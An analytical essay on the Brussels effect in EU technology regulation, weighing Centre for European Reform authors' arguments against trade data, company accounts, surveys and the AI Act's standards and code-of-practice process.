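# The Centre for European Reform on whether EU technology rules become global standards

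## The Brussels effect and the Centre for European Reform

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU, either because companies apply them worldwide or because other governments copy them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012 and made it widely known with a 2019 book of the same name. Since 2021 the Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank with offices in London, Brussels and Berlin, has published papers on whether the effect holds for technology rules. These rules cover personal data, the power of large online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI), and nearly all the major companies in these fields are foreign.

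Zach Meyers, who wrote most of these papers, thinks EU influence will last if the rules are good. In an article for Competition Policy International, *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), he argues that the main conditions for the effect still hold because the EU imports more digital services than anyone else, its market is fairly open, and no other government offers a rival set of rules. If the effect fades, he would blame EU law-makers. His colleague Aslak Berg is more doubtful. Berg argues in *Europe and the global economic order* (2025) that the effect depends on the EU's weight in world trade, which is under strain, and that each new condition on access to the European market adds to that strain.

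Meyers and Berg both think the Brussels effect began as a by-product of laws meant to regulate Europe sensibly, and both complain that Brussels now pursues it as a goal. In The Telegraph's *Trump’s tech bros pose ‘existential threat’ to EU, says Brussels* (2025), Berg said the effect works because of the technical quality of EU rules as well as market size. They differ over what to worry about first. Meyers thinks the EU can add some regulation before technology firms think harder about leaving. Berg treats market access as something the EU can use up, even on laws with admirable aims.

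Whether EU technology rules become global standards matters largely because it affects who pays to meet them. Meyers writes in the Centre for European Reform's *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023) that if companies meet EU standards everywhere, customers everywhere share the cost, and European firms do not have to compete with foreign rivals working to lower standards. If companies meet them only in Europe, Europeans carry the cost alone and may get new products late. If EU rules on AI are likely to spread widely, it also matters to the whole world whether the EU designs them well, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

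### Bradford's theory

Bradford claims that the EU can regulate the world without treaties or threats. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes her definition of the Brussels effect as "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets". In her account, market forces spread EU rules, but only where five conditions all hold.

1. Market size: the jurisdiction has so many customers that foreign companies would rather meet its rules than stop selling there.
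2. Regulatory capacity: its authorities have the expertise to write detailed rules and the powers to punish firms that break them.
3. Stringent rules: it asks for more than other places do, so a product that satisfies it will usually pass elsewhere as well.
4. Inelastic targets: the rules attach to something that cannot easily move abroad to escape them, such as consumers, and not to something that can, such as capital.
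5. Non-divisibility: a company finds it cheaper, or legally or technically easier, to keep one version of a product or practice for the whole world than to keep a separate one for the EU.

A big market, capable regulators and consumers who don't move elsewhere are enough to make a company obey EU law in Europe. Whether it also follows EU rules in Brazil or Texas depends on whether those rules are the strictest and on how much it costs to maintain two versions of its product. That cost is hard to judge for software, because a company can sometimes change what a program does by region with little effort.

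The charging socket on a phone is a simpler case. A 2022 EU directive requires phones and many other portable devices sold in the EU to charge through a USB-C port. Apple had its own connector on the iPhone. Its European customers were not going to move out of the directive's reach, and a separate iPhone for Europe would have meant two designs and two production runs. Apple dropped its connector worldwide, although no US law required it to. This is the de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU where no law makes them. If Apple had kept the old connector elsewhere, the directive would have changed only the iPhones sold in the EU.

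By January 2025 the British government was considering its own USB-C requirement. Such a law would be an example of the de jure Brussels effect, in which governments outside the EU adopt EU-style laws.

The socket is close to the most favourable case for the theory, because it is a physical part that is awkward to vary by region. Britain, by contrast, tried to set its own standard. After leaving the EU, the government launched a conformity mark, UKCA, as an alternative to the EU's CE mark, but it had to go on accepting the CE mark for most products. Meyers attributes this largely to firms that saw no point in a separate assessment for a market as small as Britain's.

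Governments have more than one reason to copy EU laws. Bradford's account starts with exporters that already meet EU rules and want their home governments to impose the same costs on domestic rivals. Berg argues that copying a law takes less work than drafting one. Meyers adds that EU laws are easy to copy because they already have to suit member states with very different legal systems and levels of development.

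The usual example of both effects is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to the European Liberal Forum's *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025), many multinationals extended their European compliance to other parts of the world, and many governments modelled privacy laws on the European one. Privacy Laws & Business separates the two, classing the foreign copies of the GDPR as de jure adoption, which does not show that companies carried the law abroad. The distinction matters for forecasting because legislatures could copy a law that companies do not apply abroad, or the reverse.

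A law can also reach abroad by its own wording. An extraterritorial rule binds a foreign firm directly, so a firm that follows it is obeying the law rather than choosing to extend it. In *Where EU digital law stops*, Schrepel (2026) examined 34 EU digital laws and found 273 provisions that determine whom each law covers. Twenty of the 34 laws apply to firms with no establishment in the EU, but none of the five dating from 2000 to 2015 did. Twelve of the 34 now require a foreign firm to keep a representative in the EU to deal with the authorities. The GDPR introduced this requirement in its modern form in 2016, and no other law in the set used it until 2021.

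Schrepel goes a little too far in calling the result a map of the Brussels effect as the legislator drew it. The provisions show where the EU claims authority, but a company can comply with all of them in its European business while behaving quite differently elsewhere.

Berg warns about rules with this kind of reach, especially those that work through trade. He contrasts the carbon border adjustment mechanism, which puts a charge on certain imports based on the carbon emitted in making them, with the Deforestation Regulation, which aims to keep goods linked to deforestation out of the EU. Importers who are not ready for the carbon rules can still trade if they pay the carbon price, but those who cannot meet the deforestation rules cannot trade at all. Berg accepts the carbon charge because climate change is a high priority and European producers increasingly pay for their own emissions.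 He would reserve extraterritorial trade rules for cases about as strong as this one.

### The four laws

The argument about technology is mostly about four laws. One of them, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. It covers organisations established in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. They need a legal ground for using personal data, must let people see and correct their data, and may send it out of the EU only under certain safeguards.

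The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, listed seven companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, ByteDance and Booking.com. They face fixed duties and bans. For instance, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products or combine a person's data across its services without consent.

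The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries with users in the EU, including web hosts, marketplaces and social networks, even if they have no office there. They must deal with reports of illegal content, and the very largest must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, such as those to elections or children.

The Centre for Future Generations explains that the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to companies that bring AI systems to the EU market, wherever they are based, and to organisations in the EU that use such systems in their work. The Act bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive areas such as hiring. Makers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties. An amending law of 2025–26, the AI omnibus, delays and simplifies some of these obligations.

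The AI Act also reaches further outside the EU than the other 33 laws in Schrepel's collection, because it can apply when only a system's output enters the EU. Schrepel's example is a Californian company that sells résumé-screening software to an employer in Texas and runs it on American servers. If the employer uses the software's scores to fill a post in its Paris office, the Californian company falls under the Act.

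### The CER, its donors and its authors

The Centre for European Reform (CER) was founded in 1998, according to its *Mission statement*. It began in London and opened offices in Brussels in January 2017 and Berlin in October 2018, after Britain had voted to leave the EU. It had a staff of 12 and produced 52 papers in 2025, according to *Europe’s future*, its annual report for that year. In *About the CER*, it describes itself as "pro-European but not uncritical". It regards European integration as largely beneficial but thinks the EU works badly in many respects, and it wants the EU to be open and to take on more in the world.

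Private donors, including technology companies, provide most of the Centre for European Reform's (CER) money. Its *Corporate members* page sorts donors into two bands, without stating a currency. The upper band, from 30,000 to 50,000, has thirteen names, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The lower band includes the online retailer SHEIN, the telecoms company Vodafone and two anonymous donors. Google is not on the list. At least four of the seven DMA gatekeepers therefore fund the CER. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA against them, also funds it and is listed under a separate heading for projects and events.

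The Centre for European Reform's *Integrity statement* bars researchers from lobbying for donors. It also says that the CER has enough sources of funding that no single donor can influence its conclusions, and that it does not impose "lines to take" on its staff. These are the CER's own assurances, though its papers lend them some support. In 2023 Meyers told the United States to accept that its technology firms would have to live with EU rules, and in July 2025, in *In transatlantic trade talks*, he urged the EU not to rewrite its digital policy to placate Donald Trump. One would not expect a spokesman for Apple or Meta to take either position. But Meyers also recommends open markets, rules that do not annoy consumers and technical standards written with industry, all of which a large foreign platform could happily endorse. His argument should not be dismissed for that reason, but it should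 be checked against other evidence where it relies on what companies do or threaten to do.

Meyers was the CER's assistant director and technology expert until January 2025. After four years there, he became director of research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) in Brussels, and he remains a non-resident associate fellow of the CER. CERRE's members include regulators and large technology firms. CERRE acknowledged support or input from Apple, Amazon, Booking.com, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the Irish and Greek communications regulators for *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), by Meyers, de Streel and Manganelli. The report attributes its views to the authors alone.

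Berg was a CER research fellow working on trade policy and international economics when he published his paper in January 2025. His examples reflect that background. He writes about carbon, deforestation and supply-chain reporting, while Meyers writes about apps and AI models. The CER has no house position on the Brussels effect. Its papers present their authors' views, and Meyers and Berg published different assessments in the same month.

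Meyers himself became warier over time. In December 2023 he called predictions of the effect's decline too pessimistic. Thirteen months later he saw signs that the EU may have pushed it too far. The main publications by CER authors on EU technology policy and the reach of EU rules are these:

- 4 May 2021: *Taming ‘Big Tech’: How the Digital Markets Act should identify gatekeepers*
- 1 June 2021: *Can the EU set a global rulebook for Big Tech?*
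- 13 July 2021: *Reality bytes: The limits of transatlantic digital co-operation*
- 8 December 2023: *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated*
- 13 December 2023: *Ignore the nay-sayers: Brussels will continue to rule the tech world*
- 20 February 2024: *Helping Europe's digital economy take off: An agenda for the next Commission*
- 25 July 2024: *In the UK’s plans for AI, Brussels still looms large*
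- 6 December 2024: *Implementing the AI Act: The Commission’s first big test for better regulation*
- 3 January 2025: *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*
- January 2025: *Europe and the global economic order*
- 18 July 2025: *In transatlantic trade talks, the EU must keep digital policy off the table*
- 27 May 2026: *Europe has produced tech champions: Here is what they can teach us*
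- 7 July 2026: *Should the EU’s tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*

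## Market size and companies' choices

People who doubt the Brussels effect often begin with the size of the European economy, which Meyers considers the wrong measure. He cites The Economist, which has suggested that Europe has too few technology giants to have much influence, and the Financial Times, which has pointed to the EU's shrinking share of the world economy. He replied to both in his 2023 paper for the Centre for European Reform and again in 2025 in Competition Policy International.

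### The importer argument

Meyers argues that the most important importers, not the biggest economies, set the rules in cross-border trade. Because EU digital laws mostly regulate how companies deliver services, he looks at imports of services and finds that the EU takes about 30 per cent of the world total. Among the companies that the laws affect most, he notes that Meta earns 22 per cent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 per cent.

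Finally, Meyers considers what a company can do if it dislikes the rules. A carmaker can ship its cars to another market, but a social network that closes in Europe loses its European revenue and frees up nothing to sell elsewhere, because it already takes users almost everywhere and can add one more at almost no cost. He therefore thinks digital firms may be more exposed to the Brussels effect than makers of goods, although many people assume the opposite.

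Meyers's figure of 30 per cent is hard to reproduce. He does not say in the text whether it includes trade between member states, and neither way of counting gives 30. Eurostat's *World trade in services* puts the EU's share at 23.8 per cent in 2023, counting only imports from outside the EU. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) gives 22.6 per cent for 2025 on the same basis. Adding trade between member states to both the EU's imports and the world total raises the share to about 36.5 per cent. The EU and Britain together account for 28.9 per cent, so Meyers may have used a wider definition of Europe, but that is a guess.

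The EU ranks first on all of these measures. On the narrower measure, the United States accounted for 12.2 per cent of world services imports in 2025 and China for 8.7 per cent. The EU's imports from outside the bloc grew by 10 per cent that year, compared with 7 per cent for the world, though a weaker dollar probably explains some of the difference.

A bigger problem is that services include freight and foreign holidays as well as software. The WTO has a separate table for services delivered over computer networks. Twelve EU countries are among the thirty largest importers of these services, and they took about 40 per cent of the world total in 2025, including purchases from each other. That is a little above the 36.5 per cent for all services, which fits Meyers's view that the EU's position is particularly strong in digital trade. But Ireland alone accounts for more than a quarter of the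 twelve countries' purchases. Many American technology companies have their European base there, and some of Ireland's imports are presumably payments from these subsidiaries to their parent companies.

Import figures in ordinary trade statistics also exclude services that non-EU suppliers sell through a business presence in the EU. Such sales made up 58.9 per cent of the services these suppliers sold to the EU in 2024, according to the Eurostat data in The Brussels Times' *EU service imports near €3.5 trillion as foreign firms dominate*. The import share is therefore a rough stand-in for how much foreign companies would lose by leaving, which is what Meyers needs to know.

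Company accounts come closer, but their figures for "Europe" cover more than the EU. In its annual report for 2025, Meta attributed 23.2 per cent of its revenue to Europe ($46.6 billion out of $201.0 billion), counting Russia and Turkey as European. Asia-Pacific brought in 26.8 per cent, so Meyers's statement that Europe comes second only to the United States holds only if Europe is compared with single countries. Meta also sorts revenue by the address of the customer, usually an advertiser. What a Chinese shop pays to reach French users therefore counts as Asian revenue, although EU law protects those users.

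In *Segment Information and Geographic Data*, Apple defines Europe even more broadly, to include India, the Middle East and Africa. Apple reported sales of $111.0 billion for this segment in its 2025 financial year, up from $101.3 billion the year before and second to the Americas. In the last three months of 2025, the segment made up 26.5 per cent of all sales, according to Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*. The EU's own share must be lower. Even so, either company would take a very large loss if it gave up Europe, so this part of Meyers's argument still holds after the corrections.

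### Berg and Zuleeg on Europe's declining weight

Berg agrees that the EU's share of world trade is perhaps the best measure of its influence over standards, but he is less sure that the EU will keep that share. The current 27 members produced 28 per cent of world GDP in 1960 and 16.5 per cent now. The EU has kept its place in world trade only because its trade has grown relative to its economy. Trade as a share of GDP is now almost twice as large in the EU as in the United States. Berg thinks this ratio is unlikely to rise further, so the EU can maintain its share of world trade only if its economy grows faster.

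Regulation can make the problem worse, in what Berg calls a vicious cycle. Each new condition on access to the European market makes it more expensive to sell there. If some exporters sell elsewhere instead, the EU's share of trade falls, and its next rule has less influence.

His evidence comes from trade in goods, and he accepts that technology may be different. He writes that a company with a global platform may well prefer a single set of rules, whereas a supplier of raw materials might follow the stricter and more expensive rule only where it has to. Meyers's point about diversion also weakens the cycle for digital services, because a platform gains nothing elsewhere by selling less in Europe. In technology, the cycle would have to start with companies holding back new products or with the EU closing part of its own market.

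A third assessment from January 2025 was much bleaker. On 15 January, five days before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuleeg (2025) declared the effect finished in *The Death of the Brussels Effect*. Zuleeg, who heads the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, thought Europe's economic decline and its lag in new technologies had already weakened the effect, and that Elon Musk's political interference and Meta's decision to abolish independent fact-checking had ended it. From then on, he wrote, American interests and ideology would shape what companies do around the world, with some resistance from China.

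Zuleeg's comment is three paragraphs long and has no trade figures. Neither of his examples involves a company giving up European customers, and the EU's services imports kept growing in the year after he wrote. His better point is that the size of the European market may not be enough to protect EU rules if Washington punishes foreign governments for regulating American companies.

### Leaving, splitting or applying a rule worldwide

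Under Bradford's conditions, a large market makes companies comply in Europe but does not by itself make them follow EU rules elsewhere. A small example with made-up numbers, not taken from Meyers or Berg, shows how the two decisions differ.

Suppose a new EU rule affects a foreign company's product. The company makes a profit of V in the EU, and complying there costs c. Keeping a separate version for the EU costs a further s. If the company applies the rule everywhere, it avoids s but loses w in other countries, perhaps because customers dislike the change or because the old practice made money. Let V be 24, c be 3 and s be 4.

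| Choice | What it costs | If w = 1 | If w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | V | 24 | 24 |
| Build an EU-only version | c + s | 7 | 7 |
| Apply the rule worldwide | c + w | 4 | 9 |

The company applies the rule worldwide when w is 1 and builds an EU-only version when w is 6. Doubling V to 48 or halving it to 12 changes neither result. V only has to be large enough to keep the company in Europe, and after that the choice depends on whether w is smaller than s. The cost of complying, c, doesn't affect this choice because the company pays it in both cases.

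Market size has an indirect influence. A company that sells mostly in the EU has little to lose elsewhere, so its w will be small. But Meta and Apple earn roughly three-quarters of their revenue outside Europe, even though they define Europe broadly, so their w can be large.

V also applies to each product, not to the whole company. Apple would not abandon a quarter of its sales over one awkward rule, but it might well hold back a new feature that earns little. The revenue figures Meyers cites can therefore be correct but of little help in predicting whether Europeans will get a particular product on time.

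### What companies have done

Meyers gives examples of companies splitting their products and of companies applying EU rules worldwide. His main example of worldwide application is the GDPR. In 2023 he wrote that many of the world's technology firms followed at least parts of it everywhere, and in 2025 he wrote that several of the largest did. "At least parts" suggests that companies decide rule by rule. For instance, letting users outside Europe download their data probably costs a company little, while giving up targeted advertising everywhere would cost it a great deal.

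Social networks cannot easily separate Europeans and treat their data differently, because when one person comments on another's post, the network has to link both people's data. Meyers makes a similar point about AI models, which improve with more data and more human feedback.

Yet Meta, which runs the largest social networks, has made an EU-only version by offering Europeans paid subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram without targeted advertising. Meyers noted that Meta had not brought this offer to other regions. The subscription changes who sees advertisements and who pays but leaves the links between users intact, so a company can vary it by country much more easily.

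Microsoft and Google also made changes only in Europe. After EU competition cases, Microsoft produced versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed how it listed rival comparison-shopping sites. Meyers says these changes had very little take-up or made very little difference to the businesses they were meant to help.

He concludes from these cases that if Europeans get a better product, customers elsewhere will ask why they can't have it, and the company's reputation will suffer. But a company has good reason to confine the change to Europe if an EU rule makes its product worse. He therefore advises law-makers who want their rules to spread to write rules that people like.

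That is sensible advice, but it is incomplete. A rule can be good for customers and still expensive for the company. Some users outside Europe might like Facebook without targeted advertising, but Meta sells targeted advertising. Google would lose business to rival shopping sites in any country where it gave them better treatment. Meyers mentions the risk to a firm's competitive position only briefly, but it seems to be the main consideration for the DMA. The DMA exists to take advantages away from the largest platforms, and better drafting would do little to weaken their incentive to keep those advantages wherever the law allows.

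Companies can also delay or suspend services in the EU, and Meyers gives three examples. Meta held back Threads, its competitor to X, because the DMA limited how it could use data from Instagram. Apple did not offer its AI features to EU consumers when it launched them elsewhere. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

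All three later became available. ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023, after about a month. Meta launched Threads in the EU on 14 December 2023, six days after Meyers cited its absence. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones and iPads in the EU in spring 2025, a few months after he described the decision to withhold them as a sign that the EU may have gone too far. On this evidence, companies tend to delay products in Europe rather than abandon the market, as one would expect from his importer argument. The delays may still do harm. A few months without a social network hardly matters, but Meyers is right to worry more about delays to AI tools that could make European businesses more productive.

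### Data transfers and cloud contracts

Some EU rules take away companies' choice by requiring different treatment for Europe. Meyers regards these rules as self-sabotage, and his condition that the market stay open is partly about them.

Meyers's first case is the GDPR's limits on sending personal data abroad. National authorities have applied them in ways that make transfers increasingly difficult, and European courts have twice struck down the arrangements that let data flow freely to the United States. A global company then has to handle Europeans' data separately, even if it protects that data well everywhere. It cannot extend this practice to the rest of the world, because the rule is about keeping European data apart. He also sees a double standard, because data still flows freely to member states whose surveillance practices EU courts have found to breach fundamental rights.

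Cloud computing customers rent storage and software that a provider runs remotely. Some EU law-makers wanted cybersecurity rules that would restrict foreign cloud providers unless they could prove they were immune to non-EU laws. An American company would remain subject to American law even if it moved its servers to Europe. Meyers called the demand unrealistic because the US government was unlikely to give up its powers to obtain data.

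The Commission has since proposed something narrower, the Cloud and AI Development Act. Meyers explained in July 2026 that member states would assess how badly a foreign government could disrupt or spy on each public activity that uses the cloud, then give the activity an assurance level. At the basic level, the provider would have to store and process data in the EU. Higher levels, for areas such as defence, would require increasing independence from foreign countries. Providers from trusted countries, probably including the United States, could still qualify for some levels. The Commission expects the law to close 1 to 10 per cent of government cloud contracts to non-EU providers, depending on how it is implemented.

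This is a small part of the market. Member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the big American cloud companies, and a tenth of that would be about €1 billion. Meyers gives €200 billion as the expected size of the whole European cloud market, public and private, by 2028. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now hold about 70 per cent of that market. The proposal would let the Commission extend the rules to private firms in highly critical areas such as energy. That would matter more, though Meyers expects any extension to be tightly targeted.

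He is also less critical of this proposal than of the earlier one, and thinks it wise to concentrate on public purchasing. The proposal won't do much to shrink the trade on which Berg says influence rests, but it won't spread EU practices either. The American companies already sell "sovereign" cloud services for Europe, which keep data in the EU, use encryption to hide it from the provider and sometimes involve a European-controlled joint venture. The proposal would give companies more reason to build such EU-only versions.

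### A survey of German manufacturers

Meyers relies mostly on well-known cases, and there is little systematic evidence on what ordinary companies do. One attempt to collect some comes from the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank unconnected with the CER. Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter (2026) worked with wvib, an association of manufacturers in south-west Germany, to survey 40 companies for *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect*. They asked about rules for products, such as safety and labelling, and rules for how companies make them, such as those on emissions or data protection.

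Of the companies surveyed, 45 per cent agreed completely that their products had to meet EU product rules when sold outside the EU, and 27.5 per cent agreed partly. On balance, 70 per cent saw this as a disadvantage, mainly because of higher production costs, and 7.5 per cent saw it as an advantage. Fewer companies, 57.5 per cent, said that they had to follow EU production rules at least partly when manufacturing abroad. Opinion on this was more divided, with 42.5 per cent against and 27.5 per cent in favour.

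These answers are awkward for anyone who defends strict rules by saying that their spread helps European business. Meyers argues that the Brussels effect protects European firms from rivals with lower standards. The manufacturers counted more equal competition as a benefit of production rules, but most saw little or no advantage in the spread of product rules. But they were judging how the rules affected their own sales and production abroad, while Meyers is also thinking of foreign competitors selling in Europe.

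The survey is weak evidence. With 40 respondents, each company counts for 2.5 percentage points, and Kullas and colleagues do not explain how they selected the respondents. Members of one regional association may not resemble German industry as a whole. The questions also asked whether companies had to comply "de jure or de facto", so the answers don't distinguish firms obeying a foreign copy of an EU law from firms that chose to use a single design, which would be the most useful distinction to have.

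Kullas and colleagues also searched about 200,000 EU documents from 2012 to 2025 for the phrase "Brussels effect" and related terms. They found 71 references, only two of which used the phrase itself, and concluded that the EU invokes the idea to justify ambitious laws. Meyers and Berg make a similar complaint. But 71 references in 14 years is weak evidence for it, and 44 of them were to "extraterritorial application", which can also describe other countries' laws, such as the American sanctions that the EU tries to block.

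The survey also provides little information about technology companies, which can often sell different versions of their products in different markets more cheaply than manufacturers can. Kullas and colleagues treat AI as a special case and think it is too early to judge how far the EU's AI rules will spread.

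## Which parts of the AI Act could spread, and the charge of over-regulation

In July 2024, a week before the AI Act entered into force, Meyers predicted that its rules on general-purpose AI models would have more influence abroad than its rules on building or using AI systems for particular tasks.

### Models and their uses

Developers of large models usually want to sell the same model everywhere, because wide use brings in customers and useful feedback. A separate model for Europe would lose some of these benefits, so Meyers thought developers of the most advanced models might comply with the EU's rules worldwide.

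The content of the rules also makes it easier for them to spread. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them for safety, report to the authorities and protect them from cyberattacks. Meyers pointed out that similar principles already had support from the G7, Britain's AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities loses little in other markets by following the EU's testing rules.

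Uses of AI are easier to separate by market. A company can let software rank job applicants in Texas and have a person do it in Paris. Meyers cited Apple's delayed AI features as an example of a firm adapting to Europe. He also noted that governments agree less about which uses are dangerous than about the need to make powerful models safe.

Two earlier forecasts, made when the AI Act was still a proposal and law-makers had not settled its rules on general-purpose models, support part of this. Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that developers might make such models, which they called foundation models, comply with EU rules worldwide anyway, so that products built on them would meet EU requirements by default. They thought worldwide compliance was less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, whose markets tend to be regional.

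But they also expected some high-risk AI systems, including medical devices and some software for managing workers, to follow EU rules abroad. Their reason was "early forking". If a rule affects a basic choice early in development, a company that wants an EU-only version has to maintain two products from that point on.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reached a similar conclusion by looking at how closely each system is tied to an international network or production line. LinkedIn's software for matching people to jobs learns from members all over the world, so LinkedIn would struggle to change it only for Europeans. A contractor that builds a separate hiring model for each client could easily follow the Act for European clients and ignore it for the rest. Manufacturers would probably keep one production process for machines that contain AI. Websites would tell all visitors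 when they were talking to a chatbot, because the notice costs almost nothing. Phone apps that already differ by country might show it only in Europe.

In all three forecasts, local uses are the least likely to spread EU rules abroad. Meyers's division is a little too simple, though, because some uses of AI, such as medical devices and LinkedIn's job-matching software, are hard to split by region. Selling one model everywhere also doesn't guarantee identical practices, since a developer can file documents only with European regulators or release the model three months later in Europe than elsewhere.

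### How a vague duty becomes a practical one

Much of the AI Act is too general for an engineer to follow directly. For example, the provider of a high-risk AI system must reduce the system's risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Harmonised standards are supposed to explain what that means in practice.

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard. Companies, including some from outside Europe, take part in the drafting and usually decide by consensus. The Commission then checks the result against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and regulators then presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. A company may choose another method, but then it has to defend its choice.

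Writing the standards takes a long time. The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, which Meyers called unrealistic in December 2024. The deadline later moved to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The first standard, on how providers should manage quality, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

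To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip its final vote if an earlier consultation and vote went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the consultation will be left for the next version of the standard. Meyers thinks consensus makes standards slow but credible, so on his argument the shortcut would make them less credible. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

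For general-purpose models, the Act provides a voluntary code of practice to fill the gap until standards exist. The code covers what developers disclose about their models, how they find and reduce risks, and how they keep the models secure. Developers must show that they comply with the Act, either by following the code or in some other way.

### The 81 per cent figure

Meyers thinks European standards have immense influence abroad. As evidence, he wrote in July 2024 that 81 per cent of CENELEC's standards were identical to global ones. He repeated the figure that December.

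The figure is real, but CENELEC, which covers electrical technology, gives 81 per cent as the share of its documents that are identical to, or based on, those of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide standards body. At the end of 2025, 75 per cent were identical, 6 per cent were IEC standards with European changes and 19 per cent were purely European.

The standards match largely because Europe adopts international ones. CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)* explains that, under the Frankfurt Agreement, CENELEC opens a matching project when the IEC proposes a new standard, and both bodies vote on it over the same period. CENELEC's members also take part in the IEC's work, so Europeans may well shape many of these standards. But the figure would still be 81 per cent if they had no influence. It would be more useful to know how many companies outside Europe follow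 the 19 per cent that are purely European.

Brookings draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that close work between European and international standards bodies lets foreign companies and governments help decide what EU rules mean in practice. That could still help European rules spread, since companies are more willing to follow a standard worldwide if they helped to write it. But if the EU simply adopts an international standard, the use of that standard in Japan or Brazil isn't evidence of European influence.

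CENELEC's past record is also weak evidence about AI. The first AI Act standard has "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes" in its title, and companies outside Europe have no obvious reason to adopt it unless they sell there.

### The charge of over-regulation

In 2024, two former Italian prime ministers wrote influential reports for the EU, Enrico Letta on its single market and Mario Draghi on its competitiveness. Both men blamed complicated and uncertain regulation for some of Europe's economic weakness, and Draghi's report contains the line "we are killing our companies". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised to simplify regulation.

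Meyers accepts much of the charge of over-regulation. In its previous term the EU passed wide-ranging laws on cybersecurity, digital competition, AI, online safety and data sharing, and he says many of them overlap or contradict one another. National authorities can add to the problem. EU laws are supposed to spare companies from dealing with different rules in each member state, but authorities have interpreted the GDPR differently across countries, and sometimes within the same country.

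But he sees regulation as a contributing factor in Europe's weakness in technology rather than the main cause. Like Draghi, he also points to the lack of a single European capital market and a single market for goods and services that doesn't work properly. He also cites a European Investment Bank survey in which American firms were more likely than European ones to call business regulation a barrier to investment.

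The survey is a useful check on the idea that Europe regulates and America does not. It can't settle the matter, because firms differ in what they consider a barrier, and the survey misses companies that regulation prevented from starting. Meyers's more cautious claim, that regulation contributes but probably matters less than finance and market size, is easier to defend.

### Meyers's verdict on the AI Act

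In December 2024 Meyers gave the AI Act a mixed review against the EU's own principles of better regulation. He liked its wording, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to "mitigate" risks rather than "eliminate" them, which may be impossible. High-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. These words let regulators expect more as the technology improves, without a new law.

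Meyers disliked how the Act divides enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Each member state appoints its own authorities to supervise AI systems, and one might choose its data protection agency while another chooses a product-safety regulator. He expected these authorities to have different priorities and to interpret the law differently.

His praise and his criticism are connected, because flexible wording works well only if regulators apply it consistently. A company that wants to use the European meaning of "appropriate" as its global standard needs to know what that meaning is, but regulators may interpret the word in different ways. The rules for general-purpose models largely avoid this problem because they have a single enforcer. This is another reason, besides those Meyers gave in July, that they have a better chance of spreading.

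Meyers was also worried about the code of practice, which the AI Office had only nine months from the Act's entry into force to produce. The office first planned to work mostly with AI developers in private, but after criticism it invited nearly a thousand participants. Meyers thought it sensible to open the process, but doubted that anyone could properly assess so many views in the time available. He feared that the code would include untested ideas or demands that law-makers had never agreed to.

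Meyers (2025) was harsher the next year, calling the code a "cautionary tale" in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. He read the Act as leaving most of the drafting to developers and national regulators, with the AI Office approving the result, and he objected that civil society groups had been given a significant say. Developers do know their models best, as he argues, but they also have the most to gain from an undemanding code. He reported that industry thought the drafts unrealistic, while another critic thought them so prescriptive that companies would tick boxes and forget the purpose.

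In the same article, Meyers warned that the real burden of the Act would probably come from what it requires AI firms to do, whereas the simplification reforms then under discussion were mostly about reporting and administration.

### Who signed the code

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. This was very close to what Meyers had feared, but most leading Western developers evidently found the code tolerable.

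A company that signs the code may not follow it outside Europe. The safety chapter is the most likely to have effects abroad, because developers test a model before releasing it and then sell the tested model everywhere. Companies can much more easily confine a copyright policy or documents for regulators to Europe. But even the safety testing is hard to credit to the EU, since several signatories were testing their models for dangerous abilities before the code existed.

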